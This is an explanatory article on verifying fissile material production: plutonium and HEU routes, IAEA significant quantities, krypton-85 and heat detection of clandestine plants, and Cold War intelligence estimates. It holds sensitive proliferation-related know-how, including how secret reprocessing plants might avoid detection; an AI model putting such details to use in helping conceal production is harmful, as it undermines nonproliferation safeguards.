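# Why fissile material production could be verified, and how it became a basis for nuclear arms control

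## What fissile material is and why control was aimed at it

Fissile material is material that can sustain an explosive nuclear chain reaction. In practice the term covers highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium that has been chemically separated from used reactor fuel. Every nuclear weapon contains at least one of them. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 used HEU, and the Nagasaki bomb, three days later, used plutonium. Since 1946 most plans to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have tried to control how states make these two substances. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects the plants that handle them, and governments have discussed for decades a treaty that would end production of both substances for weapons.

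Arms control focused on fissile material because HEU and plutonium come only from industrial plants, which for decades were large, few and hard to hide. Bomb designs, scientists and finished warheads are harder to control, since anyone can copy a design, scientists take their knowledge with them, and a warhead fits in a truck. This reasoning works well for reactors and the first big enrichment plants, but much less well for the centrifuge plants that replaced those early enrichment plants. The best-known treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union hardly drew on it, since they mostly counted missiles and launchers.

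### The chain reaction

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, or fissions, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. If on average more than one of those neutrons causes another fission, the number of fissions multiplies, and in a weapon this happens fast enough to cause an explosion. A small lump of material loses a larger share of its neutrons through its surface than a large one does, so it takes a minimum amount, called the critical mass, to sustain the reaction. The critical mass depends on the shape, density and purity of the material and on what surrounds it.

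Neither weapon material occurs naturally in usable form. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons and cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Natural uranium can fuel a suitably built reactor, but no amount of it will explode. Plutonium-239 decays too quickly, on a geological timescale, for more than traces to remain in the ground, so a state that wants it has to make it.

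All fissile material starts with uranium, and the first official study of its control built its case on that fact. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) called uranium "the only natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction". It is usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the State Department committee that commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the five consultants who wrote it. The consultants reasoned that protection against misuse would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Thorium, a somewhat more abundant metal, cannot sustain a chain reaction alone, but a reactor that already has uranium can turn thorium into an explosive material (uranium-233). They therefore wanted thorium under control too, as insurance against leaks of uranium.

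They did not expect anyone to reproduce on earth the fusion of light nuclei that powers the sun, but the United States detonated a thermonuclear device in 1952. The argument about uranium still held because, according to a 1950 State Department document, no thermonuclear weapon then appeared possible that did not begin with an atomic explosion using plutonium or uranium. Mian writes in *Toward a fissile material (cut-off) treaty* (2010) that a typical modern thermonuclear warhead may contain about 25 kg of HEU and 4 kg of plutonium.

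### Two production routes

The first route is enrichment. One plant converts purified uranium into uranium hexafluoride gas, and an enrichment plant then raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium with 20% or more uranium-235 counts as highly enriched, and weapons typically use about 90%. Enrichment is laborious because uranium-235 and uranium-238 are the same element and react almost identically, so separating them relies on a mass difference of little more than 1%.

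The second route uses a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-239 by way of two short-lived isotopes. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel, which is intensely radioactive, and extracts the plutonium. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, the plant can separate them chemically.

Either route is enough for a bomb, so a system that covered only one would leave the other open. Mian writes that making the material is the main technical challenge for those seeking nuclear weapons. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, reconstructed the schedule of the Hiroshima bomb. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, delivered its uranium in batches over about a year, while Cochran estimates that the laboratory at Los Alamos needed nine days or less to turn the last of the metal into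 finished components. Inspectors who wait until the metal is being made into components therefore have very little time to act.

### How much is enough for a bomb

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* sets a "significant quantity" of each material for inspectors to work to. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for HEU. For uranium below 20% enrichment, which would need more work before use in a weapon, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, roughly the amount in 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

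The IAEA defines each of these amounts as the approximate quantity for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The amounts include material that a state would unavoidably lose in conversion and manufacture, and the agency warns against confusing them with critical masses. People often describe them as what a first, Nagasaki-type bomb requires, which is adequate as a rough guide. An advisory group of safeguards experts recommended the numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

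Cochran and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA's values for plutonium and HEU are not technically defensible and should be cut by a factor of about eight. Dividing by eight gives about 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235, close to the group's estimates for a one-kiloton weapon built by a state with high technical skill. For a 20-kiloton bomb, about the yield at Nagasaki, built by a state with low skill, the same estimates give 6 kg of plutonium. With some allowance for manufacturing losses, the IAEA's 8 kg looks reasonable. Much of the dispute is therefore about what level of skill and what yield inspectors should assume.

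Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, makes a similar point about the US Department of Energy, which uses 4 kg for plutonium because it assumes a different adversary. He also objects to the common description of the significant quantity as the minimum needed for a bomb. But he explains that the number has not changed because halving the plutonium value would mean inspecting about twice as often, and the member states of a chronically underfunded agency would have to pay for it. Nobody in this argument doubts that material is the right thing to count. The lower figures change how small a loss inspectors must be able to detect, and a system designed around 8 kg offers less reassurance about a state that can build a bomb with 4 kg.

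### The argument of 1946

Five consultants wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report: two company executives (Chester Barnard and Harry Winne), an industrial chemist (Charles Thomas), the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. They worked for about seven weeks. Like most people at the time, they began with the idea of outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check compliance, but by the end they had rejected it.

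Knowledge was a poor basis for control because, the consultants wrote, the basic science was worldwide and competent scientists everywhere already knew the principal findings. Acheson's committee roughly estimated the delay that secrecy could provide, writing in its covering letter that releasing the information governments needed to debate a control plan might save a well-equipped country as much as one year out of five. Watching the scientists was possible in principle but would have meant checking the whereabouts and employment of scientists, technologists and probably students, which the consultants expected Americans to resent as much as anyone.

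A ban on only the finished weapon had a different flaw, because a state could lawfully own everything that leads up to a bomb, and other states would have only its promise to stop there. The consultants observed that peaceful and military atomic development "are in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". Plutonium that a reactor makes for power, for example, can also be used in a bomb.

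*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* defined an activity as "dangerous" if it solved one of the three major problems of making atomic weapons: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in suitable quality and quantity, and turning these into weapons. Its list of such activities included uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium-producing reactors, separation plants and research on atomic explosives. Material was therefore never the only target, but the report's consultants thought the production plants might be the most dangerous part of the list.

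The consultants unanimously saw "no prospect of security against atomic warfare" in agreements that let nations go on owning such plants and relied only on inspection and similar police methods. Some of their reasons were practical. A single diffusion plant (the type then enriching uranium at Oak Ridge) would need an estimated 300 inspectors to offer any real hope of guarding against diversion, the removal of material for a forbidden use. The inspectors would have to understand the technology as well as the operators did, or they would not recognise a new kind of plant. Good people would not take the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". The deeper reason was that two hostile states, each running plants a short step from a weapons programme, would suspect one another whatever the inspectors reported, and this suspicion would give each a motive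 to cheat.

Barnard and colleagues proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the mines, the enrichment plants and the plutonium-producing reactors. Any national mine or plant would then be a violation in itself, and nobody would need to prove what its owner intended. They argued that inspectors can spot a forbidden plant much more easily than they can establish that someone is using a lawful plant for a forbidden purpose.

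The logic is strong and has outlived the plan. The United States took an altered version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, where it went no further. Two of the original plan's technical assumptions were weaker. The consultants believed that operators could "denature" uranium-235 and plutonium, making them unsuitable for bombs but still good for power, and they counted on this to leave about half of future atomic power under national control. The claim drew questions at once. A State Department press release of 9 April 1946 reported that General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime bomb project, had convened leading scientists to consider how much safety denaturing gave. The idea partly survives for uranium in the 20% line between low and high enrichment. It failed for plutonium because, as Mian notes, almost any isotopic mixture will make a weapon. The International Panel on Fissile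 Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2007* (2007) estimated that about 8 kg of power-reactor plutonium is enough for a simple weapon.

The other assumption was that enrichment plants would stay large. The plants of 1946 were "huge and bulky in the extreme" and consumed enormous amounts of power. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said this would quite probably always be so, but added that it was "not a law of nature". That caveat identified a weakness in the report's own case, which was that a secret programme from mine to bomb should be impossible to hide because the whole effort was so vast.

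### Correct, and complete

The system eventually adopted is much like the one the consultants had rejected, in which states own the plants and international inspectors check them. The IAEA calls its system of declarations, measurement and inspection "safeguards". Under the 1946 plan, the only large-scale inspections were expected to be of raw materials, whereas the standard safeguards agreement exempts uranium still in mining or ore processing.

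Under such a system, inspectors have to check separately whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Suppose a state reports one enrichment plant and the uranium in it. Inspectors can confirm that the report is correct, to within the error of their instruments, by measuring the uranium and comparing the result with the plant's records. Measurements there cannot show whether the state has a second, undeclared plant. Inspectors need other evidence for that, such as satellite images, trade records, environmental samples or an informant, and a search that finds nothing is weaker proof than a measurement that agrees with the records.

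In states that have placed all their nuclear material under safeguards, the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. The first aim concerns whether a state's declarations are correct, and the third whether they are complete. The second concerns both, because inspectors know about the plant but not everything that happens in it. For a long time the agency concentrated on declared plants. Then, as Meerburg and von Hippel recount in *Complete Cutoff*, Iraq's undeclared enrichment programme was discovered in 1991. The agency then gained more power to look for hidden activity, chiefly through the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives it more information and wider access in states that accept it. Even so, the IAEA promises "credible" assurance and says that absolute assurance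 is not possible.

The Atomic Development Authority would also have had to look for hidden plants. It would not have had to argue about the purpose of visible ones, because no state could have claimed that its enrichment plant was for reactor fuel. Under the present system, states can make that claim, and inspectors have to test it plant by plant.

### Four kinds of nuclear agreement

An agreement's purpose determines whether controls on fissile material matter to it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is meant to stop the spread of weapons to more states. Its members without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, so the treaty depends directly on whether their declarations of that material are correct and complete. Agreements that limit arsenals, such as the strategic arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, cap missiles, bombers and the warheads assigned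 to them, so a party can comply while its plants go on producing plutonium. Test bans, such as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, forbid nuclear explosions, which seismometers and other sensors can detect from far away without anyone entering a plant.

A ban on production would be a fourth kind, but no such treaty exists. The proposed cutoff treaty would forbid all members to make fissile material for weapons, which Mian points out would put nuclear-armed states under the same production rule as states without weapons. It would cap the supply of new material but leave existing stocks alone, unless the negotiators agreed to go further. Many governments without nuclear weapons, joined by Pakistan, object to leaving out those stocks. According to Meerburg and von Hippel, they argue that some stocks are so large that a cutoff would place no practical limit on the number of weapons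 their owners could build. Mian's figures from 2010 support this argument. A thousand weapons would need only about 5 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, and the world then held about 500 tonnes of separated plutonium, roughly half of it civilian and all of it usable in weapons.

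## Detecting plutonium production

A state that makes plutonium in secret has to hide both a reactor and a reprocessing plant. The reactor gives off heat, which satellites can detect anywhere in the world. The reprocessing plant gives off little heat and can look like an ordinary factory, but it releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas, when it dissolves the used fuel. Within a few hundred kilometres of a small plant, the gas becomes too diluted to distinguish from background levels.

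### Reactor heat

A reactor cannot make plutonium without making heat, because the fissions that supply the neutrons release energy. States have mostly made weapon-grade plutonium in reactors fuelled with natural uranium. In the heavy-water type, about one plutonium atom forms for each uranium-235 atom that splits, according to Schoeppner's *Detecting Clandestine Reprocessing Activities in the Middle East* (2018). Splitting a gram of uranium-235 releases about one megawatt-day of heat (one megawatt sustained for a day), and a plutonium atom weighs almost the same as a uranium-235 atom. Each megawatt-day therefore comes with about 1 gram of plutonium, or slightly less, since some of the plutonium splits before the fuel comes out.

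At one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, producing the 8 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity takes 8,000 megawatt-days. A reactor producing 25 megawatts of heat needs 320 days of full operation, or roughly a year with stoppages. This rate is consistent with estimates for North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon. Schoeppner (2018), in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, puts its output at about 20 grams a day, or about one significant quantity a year. That implies some 20 megawatts of heat (the reactor's usual rating, 5 megawatts, refers to electricity).

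It is hard to release this much heat without being noticed. A cooling tower that removed 25 megawatts entirely by evaporation would release about 900 tonnes of water vapour a day. If river water carried the heat away instead, the reactor would warm a flow of 600 litres a second by about 10°C. Ordinary satellite photographs show the vapour above a working tower, and thermal-infrared images show warm water entering a river or the sea. On this basis, the International Panel on Fissile Materials rated reactors as detectable from orbit in its 2007 comparison of production stages. A smaller reactor would be less conspicuous, but it would produce less plutonium as well as less heat. At 5 megawatts, it would need more than four years to produce the same 8 kg.

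Many factories and small power stations give off this much heat, so a warm patch in an image does not prove there is a reactor. Analysts can also study the building and the traffic around it, and Schoeppner notes that these signs appear during construction, before the reactor starts producing heat.

A reactor's heat also doesn't reveal its purpose. A light-water power reactor, the most common commercial type, forms only about one plutonium atom for every four fissions. But a large one produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat, so by the same calculation it makes 8 kg of plutonium in about eleven days. Plants of that size are easy to find without satellites. For power reactors, verification depends on whether the used fuel stays where inspectors can count it.

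### Krypton-85 from reprocessing

Purpose-built reprocessing plants have some recognisable features, such as a long, narrow building with thick shielding walls, which satellite images may reveal during construction. Schoeppner thinks a state could avoid this by fitting a plant into an existing industrial building, so that it would look like any other factory from above. He cites a 1977 Oak Ridge National Laboratory memorandum on a "quick and simple" plant of this kind, which might separate a bomb's worth of plutonium in about a week, at considerable risk to its workers.

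Chopping up and dissolving the fuel frees the gases trapped inside it, whatever the building looks like. One of these gases is krypton-85, a product of fission that builds up in the fuel alongside the plutonium. It is a noble gas and hardly reacts with anything, so ordinary filters do not hold it and rain does not wash it out of the air.

Reprocessing releases far more krypton-85 than any other radioactive substance listed in a 1999 IAEA study, whose figures Schoeppner reproduces. Reprocessing fuel that contains 8 kg of weapon-grade plutonium and has cooled for a year releases about 110 trillion becquerels of krypton-85 (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, is next, with just over 1 trillion becquerels released to the air. Every other substance on the list, including caesium, strontium and plutonium itself, comes to less than 10 million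 becquerels.

Krypton-85's half-life of about 10.8 years also suits the purpose, because fuel that has cooled for five years still holds over 70% of the gas. Radioactive xenon is another noble gas, but its isotopes decay within days and are gone before anyone opens the fuel. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, and reprocessing plants filter it out. The review *Airborne Radioiodine* (2026) reports that their treatment systems cut iodine releases by a factor of more than 100,000.

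In his estimates, Schoeppner assumes that a plant releases at least 128 terabecquerels (TBq, trillions of becquerels) of krypton-85 for each significant quantity of plutonium, or 16 TBq per kilogram. He chose a low figure because the plutonium that weapon designers prefer gives the weakest signal per kilogram. The amount of krypton-85 reflects how many fissions took place, and reactors built for weapons produce more plutonium per fission. Their fuel contains only about 17 TBq per kilogram of plutonium when it leaves the reactor, compared with at least 32 TBq for power-reactor fuel.

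An operator could trap the krypton, and laboratories have captured 99% of it or more. Schoeppner knows of no plant that does so routinely, since the equipment is costly and difficult to run and no regulation requires it. A secret plant with a working trap would escape detection by distant air sampling, but its builders would be relying on a prototype to keep it hidden.

Measuring the gas is routine. Technicians usually draw about 10 cubic metres of air over a week through chilled charcoal, which traps the krypton, and a laboratory then counts the decays. *Modelling 85Kr datasets with python for applications in tracer hydrology* (2021) describes about 8,000 such measurements, made around the world over 60 years, and gives the method's uncertainty as about 3%.

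### Air measurements at Karlsruhe and Tokai

Two long series of measurements show how well air sampling can detect plutonium separation near a real plant. In the first, researchers took weekly samples for two and a half years between 1985 and 1988, at several distances along the Rhine Valley from a small pilot reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reported how often the researchers detected the separation of 4 kg of plutonium in a week, and the smallest rate of weapon-grade production that the samples could have revealed.

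| Distance from the plant | Detection of 4 kg separated in a week | Smallest detectable rate | Time to separate 8 kg at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 km | 80–90% | 2 g a week | about 77 years |
| 5 km | 70% | 40 g a week | about 4 years |
| 39 km | 40% | 200 g a week | about 9 months |
| 130 km | 15% | 1,000 g a week | about 2 months |

The fuel processed at Karlsruhe released about twice as much krypton per kilogram of plutonium as weapons fuel would. The percentages therefore apply to about 8 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a week, which is one significant quantity.

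According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, up to 5% of the detections were false alarms that came when Karlsruhe had released nothing, most likely because the wind had brought krypton from the big French and British plants. The false-alarm rate was below 3.5% for the stations within 40 km.

The smallest detectable rates show what a sample can reveal when the wind carries the plant's emissions to the sampler. Schoeppner calls these rates "reliably detectable", which seems too generous. At 130 km the samplers missed 85% of the weeks in which the plant separated 4 kg, so they could hardly have been relied on to catch 1 kg.

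The second series comes from Japan. From 1995 to 2001 the Meteorological Research Institute at Tsukuba, 60 km south-west of the Tokai reprocessing plant, recorded weekly averages of krypton-85 in the air, while other monitors recorded the plant's releases. The larger peaks in the two records match, and Tsukuba recorded no peaks while Tokai was shut between April 1997 and July 2000. Conditions were unusually favourable because no other reprocessing plant was operating in the region.

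Kemp and Schlosser (2008), in *A performance estimate for the detection of undeclared nuclear-fuel reprocessing*, used these data to estimate how reliably an inspectorate could detect reprocessing. They recommended raising an alarm only when krypton-85 exceeds its normal level by 0.14 becquerels per cubic metre, a threshold that should produce false alarms 0.05% of the time. With that threshold, detection depended most on the weather, and the chance of detecting continuous separation of weapon-grade plutonium was 10% at 100 grams a day, 50% at 300 grams and 80% at 900 grams.

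A plant has to keep running until it has enough material, which gives monitors repeated chances to detect it. At 100 grams a day, 8 kg takes 80 days. If each of eleven weekly samples had an independent 10% chance of detecting the plant, the chance of at least one detection would be about 69%, and daily samples would raise it further. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reported that a station at Tsukuba would have had a high probability of detecting the separation of 8 kg over any period from 1 to 190 days. A slower campaign would have kept the krypton below the threshold.

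Schoeppner's detectable rates for Tokai and Karlsruhe are not directly comparable, because they are defined differently. He gives 6,300 grams a week at Tsukuba for Tokai and only 1,000 grams a week at 130 km from Karlsruhe, and he attributes the difference to local winds. Winds surely contribute, but the Tsukuba figure equals 900 grams a day, the rate that Kemp and Schlosser expected to detect 80% of the time under a strict threshold. The Karlsruhe figure is the smallest rate that a sample could have revealed, with more tolerance for false alarms.

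### Monitoring a known plant

These results make krypton-85 useful for confirming that a plant at a known location has stopped operating. Inspectors could put a monitor in the chimney, which would work regardless of the wind, or place detectors outside the fence if the owner refused. Israel has a reprocessing plant at Dimona that no international inspector visits, inside a secure area about 1 km across at its widest. The International Panel on Fissile Materials judged from the Karlsruhe results that a few detectors just outside that area could make it "virtually impossible" for plutonium separation to go unnoticed over time.

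Schoeppner tested the idea with a weather model. He assumed that Dimona separates about 18 kg of plutonium a year and simulated a plume for every day of 2010. Two or three stations close to the plant, in the most common wind directions, gave nearly constant coverage, but coverage fell quickly with distance. Schoeppner reports that, in the same case, a detector across the border in south-western Jordan would pick up the plume on only about 10% of days.

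Yongbyon is harder to monitor because hills and prevailing winds keep its plumes close to the site. Schoeppner found that detectors outside North Korea would probably detect nothing unless the plant separated a significant quantity of plutonium every week. Detectors in Pyongyang, about 100 km away, would pick up krypton from roughly 15% of the days on which the plant released it, assuming that the plant separated 8 kg of plutonium every two months. In the 1990s, Russian intelligence officers installed American-supplied sensors in Russia's Pyongyang embassy to detect reprocessing, and observers have assumed that the sensors measured krypton-85.

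Such stations cannot measure how much plutonium a plant separates, because their readings depend on the wind and on when the plant vented its gas, as well as on how much fuel it dissolved. If a treaty allowed a plant to separate 100 kg a year, detectors outside could not show that it had separated 110 kg. Schoeppner therefore recommends remote monitoring for plants that are supposed to be shut, and regards measurements inside the plant as the best check on working ones.

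### The Soviet stockpile

Intelligence services were the first to use krypton-85, to find out how much total plutonium the Soviet Union had made. Near the end of the Second World War, American aircraft had already sampled the air over Germany for radioactive xenon. In 1949 the Hanford plant in Washington State deliberately released radioactive gases in two trials, one of them aimed at krypton-85, so that analysts could learn to recognize a working plant's emissions from the air.

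Britain and the United States then secretly sent specially equipped Canberra bombers over Soviet territory, under the name Operation Nomination and later the Music Programme. According to Schoeppner, a compressor in the bomb bay forced outside air into pressure bottles, which went to Britain for analysis. The aircraft usually flew above 6 km. Gas from the ground takes about a week to reach that height and is well mixed by then, so the samples reflected accumulated production rather than one plant's release the day before. The programme ended in 1958, when both governments concluded that the Soviet Union had enough weapons for virtually any war plan, although similar flights continued well into the 1960s.

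In the 1980s scientists outside government made the same kind of estimate from published data. Frank von Hippel, David Albright and Barbara Levi, in a Princeton University report of 1986, started from the average krypton-85 concentration in the Northern Hemisphere. They corrected for decay to get the total ever released, and subtracted what known American production had contributed. Most of the remainder had to be Soviet. In symbols, if K is the decay-corrected total, K(US) and K(other) are the releases from the United States and from everyone else, and k is the krypton released per kilogram of plutonium, then

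Soviet plutonium ≈ (K − K(US) − K(other)) / k.

Any error in the American figure or in k causes an error in the estimate. The method worked because the United States and the Soviet Union had released most of the krypton in the air, and the American releases were documented well enough to subtract. It gave a Soviet total but could not show where the plants were.

The same calculation would not reveal a small producer today. Schoeppner puts the krypton-85 in the whole atmosphere at about 5,500 petabecquerels (a petabecquerel is 1,000 TBq). Separating one significant quantity adds about 0.13 petabecquerels, or one part in 43,000, which is far smaller than the measurement uncertainty of about 3%.

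### Searching for an unknown plant

Most of today's krypton-85 comes from civilian reprocessing. In *Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85* (2015), Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker estimated that the French plant at La Hague released 226 petabecquerels in 2010. Its average daily release was as much as would come from separating nearly five significant quantities of weapon-grade plutonium. The steady background hides weak plumes everywhere, and fresh plumes from plants like La Hague cause fluctuations that resemble the signal inspectors are looking for. Schoeppner and colleagues calculated that declared plants regularly raise the concentration more than 10% above the background over about 40% of the world's land. When they simulated a secret plant in central France, its krypton made no visible difference.

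Searching for krypton-85 with fixed stations would take about 1,650 of them to cover the world's land, one in every 300 km by 300 km square, because the gas from a small plant disappears into the background within a few hundred kilometres. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's network for sampling the air for traces of nuclear explosions has only 80 stations. They can be 1,000 to 2,000 km apart because the xenon they detect decays quickly and leaves little background. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated that krypton stations would cost about a million dollars each to build, plus $100,000 to $500,000 a year to run.

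Schoeppner proposed taking air samples at random places instead, from aircraft or drones. Around any working plant there is an area, its footprint, where the krypton-85 is detectably above normal. If the footprint has area a and the search region has area A, one random sample has a chance of a/A of landing in it. With n samples a day for d days, the chance of at least one hit is

P = 1 − (1 − a/A)^(n × d).

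He set d to the time the plant needs to separate 8 kg of plutonium, reasoning that inspectors need to find the plant before it has made enough for a bomb but don't have to find it on its first day.

Schoeppner estimates that a plant separating 8 kg of plutonium a month has an average footprint of about 23,000 square km, which is 0.23% of a region of 10 million square km, roughly the size of China or the United States. About 1,000 samples, or 33 a day for a month, would give a 90% chance that at least one falls in the footprint. Schoeppner's own estimate is about 50 a day, for regions where plumes from declared plants disturb the background moderately. Inspectors would have twelve times as long to find a plant that separates 8 kg a year, but its footprint is 27 times smaller. Fifty samples a day would find it only about half the time, and a 90% chance of finding it would take about 150 a day.

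Fifty samples a day is over 18,000 a year. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reported in 2007 that the IAEA was collecting 800 to 1,000 surface swipes a year, its only environmental samples at the time. The agency had never used wide-area air sampling, which needs the approval of its governing board. Small countries are much easier to cover. Schoeppner estimates that two or three samples a day and a single aircraft would be enough for North Korea. He considers the search virtually impossible in Europe, which has about the same area as China, because of the French and British plumes.

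These estimates are weaker evidence than the measurements at Karlsruhe and Tokai. They rest on simulated plumes, which in the Middle East study came from 16 hypothetical plants under 2010 weather conditions. They also depend on a low alarm threshold. Schoeppner counts a sample as suspicious when it lies two standard deviations above normal. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of samples containing only normal background would exceed that threshold, so 50 samples a day would produce roughly one false alarm daily. Kemp and Schlosser's stricter threshold would cut that to about one every 40 days, but it would also shrink the footprint and require more samples. Schoeppner suggests sampling again the next day wherever a reading looks suspicious, which would help but require still more flights.

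Schoeppner had been less hopeful in 2016, when he and Glaser concluded in *Present and future potential of krypton-85* that only plants separating at least 8 kg of plutonium a week had a chance of being found with feasible effort. They were considering searches of the whole world, while the 2018 work mostly concerns single regions, so the two conclusions differ less than they appear to. Neither paper suggests that air sampling could now find a small plant in an unknown place without far more effort than inspectors have ever attempted.

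The krypton background would fall if civilian reprocessing ended. Schoeppner calculates that the number of samples needed would drop by about 20% on average at once, by 60% after ten years and by 90% after thirty, as the krypton already in the air decayed. He uses this to argue that a cutoff treaty should ban all reprocessing, not only reprocessing for weapons. There is little sign of a decline yet. Schoeppner gives a background of 1.36 becquerels per cubic metre for the Northern Hemisphere in 2010. *Improved and automated krypton assay for low-background xenon detectors with Auto-RGMS* (2025), a paper by physicists who have to remove krypton from dark-matter detectors, gives 1.39 ± 0.08 for Europe. New detectors that use lasers to trap and count single krypton atoms may help sooner. They need only a litre or two of air, which a small drone could carry.

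For now, the better protection against a secret reprocessing plant is to control its supply of irradiated fuel. A state can get that fuel only by taking it from a declared reactor, importing it or running a secret reactor. Where inspectors keep count of used fuel, a state that takes some from a declared reactor risks discovery at the storage pond, and one that runs a secret reactor has to hide the reactor's heat. The International Panel on Fissile Materials concluded that countries under such monitoring already face considerable obstacles to undeclared plutonium production. This protection does not apply to states such as Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have reactor fuel outside international safeguards and could reprocess it without building another reactor.

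## Detecting uranium enrichment, from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges

A state that makes its bomb from uranium needs neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant, so it can avoid releasing reactor heat and krypton-85. It does need an enrichment plant, and how easily outsiders can find that plant depends on the technology it uses. The gaseous diffusion plants of the early Cold War used a great deal of electricity, and the CIA once estimated the power supply of a Soviet plant partly from a magazine photograph. Centrifuge plants have since replaced them. A small centrifuge plant can enrich enough uranium for a bomb in a year using about as much power as two dozen American homes, and it leaks almost no uranium.

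### Separative work

An enrichment plant splits uranium into two streams: a product with a higher concentration of uranium-235 than the feed, and a waste stream, called tails, with a lower one. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* gives an example in which 1,000 kg of natural uranium becomes 4 kg of 90% enriched uranium and 996 kg of tails at 0.35%. The feed contains 7.1 kg of uranium-235, of which 3.6 kg ends up in the product. The operator leaves the other 3.5 kg in the tails because extracting more of it would take more enrichment work.

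Engineers measure that effort in separative work units (SWU). They first assign each mixture a value per kilogram that depends only on x, its share of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)).

The value is zero for an even mix of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. Separative work is the total value that the plant adds:

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f).

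Here F, P and T are the kilograms of feed, product and tails, and f, p and t are their shares of uranium-235.

Producing 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium, roughly one bomb's worth and slightly less than the IAEA's significant quantity, takes about 4,800 separative work units (SWU) and 5.5 tonnes of natural uranium feed if the plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the tails. An operator can reduce the work by using more feed, or reduce the feed by doing more work. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6 Released*, calculated that leaving 0.6% in the tails would cut the work to 3,500 SWU but raise the feed to 20 tonnes. The choice affects detection because all of the feed must first be converted to uranium hexafluoride gas, and conversion plants leak more than centrifuges do.

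Gaseous diffusion plants use far more electricity than centrifuge plants to do the same separative work. Commonly quoted figures are about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit (SWU) for diffusion and about 50 for modern centrifuges. At those rates, 4,800 SWU takes nearly 12 gigawatt-hours by diffusion and 0.24 by centrifuge. Over a year, that is an average of 1.3 megawatts for diffusion and 27 kilowatts for centrifuges. Cruder centrifuges use more power, but even at five times the modern rate the average would stay below 150 kilowatts.

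### Why diffusion plants were conspicuous

A diffusion plant pumps uranium hexafluoride against porous barriers. The molecules that contain uranium-235 are slightly lighter, so they move slightly faster and pass through a little more often. Each pass raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by less than half a percent, so the plant has to compress the gas and repeat the step thousands of times. The compressors use most of the electricity, and nearly all of that energy becomes heat that the plant has to remove.

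Enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year by gaseous diffusion takes an average of only 1.3 megawatts of electricity, while a reactor that makes 8 kg of plutonium a year gives off about 25 megawatts of heat. Cold War diffusion plants were conspicuous partly because the United States and the Soviet Union built them to supply large arsenals. The process is also hard to scale down, since even a plant with a small output needs a long series of compressors and barriers.

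Plants on that scale show up in both ordinary and thermal satellite images. According to the National Academies, images of a diffusion plant can indicate whether it is running and roughly at what level. Inspectors could also compare a plant's records of enrichment work with its electricity consumption.

### The control room at Sverdlovsk

In the 1950s, CIA analysts wanted to know how much fissile material the Soviet Union was making. They treated a plant's output as directly proportional to the power it consumed, so they tried to work out how much electricity reached each atomic site. Soviet censors kept the Urals power grid secret, and CIA managers doubted that the effort would produce reliable figures.

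Henry Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture*, a 1967 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes one successful estimate. Lowenhaupt worked in the agency's Nuclear Energy Division. In August 1958 his colleague Charles Reeves, who had once controlled the electricity supply of greater Boston, showed him a picture from the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* of the control room in Sverdlovsk where engineers ran the Urals grid. The room had a wall-sized diagram of the power stations, substations and lines, but someone had taped over the names and meters. Lowenhaupt kept pressing Reeves to decipher the diagram anyway, and Reeves did the analysis.

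Reeves first matched one long panel to the Kama hydroelectric station, whose arrangement of transmission lines he knew from a drawing in a Soviet trade journal. He then used published descriptions of new lines to trace the network from Kama to the large substation south of Sverdlovsk, and on to other stations. A British delegation had visited two of these stations in 1957 and reported five and eight generators, which matched the number of dots on the stations' panels.

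By his own count, Reeves used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs, along with reports from visiting delegations. Pictures from camera balloons showed where power lines ran through the forest. One of the most useful clues came from a book celebrating forty years of electric power in the Urals. According to the book, the first line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" was 102 miles long and had entered service in 1951. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk, where the Soviet Union had a gaseous diffusion plant.

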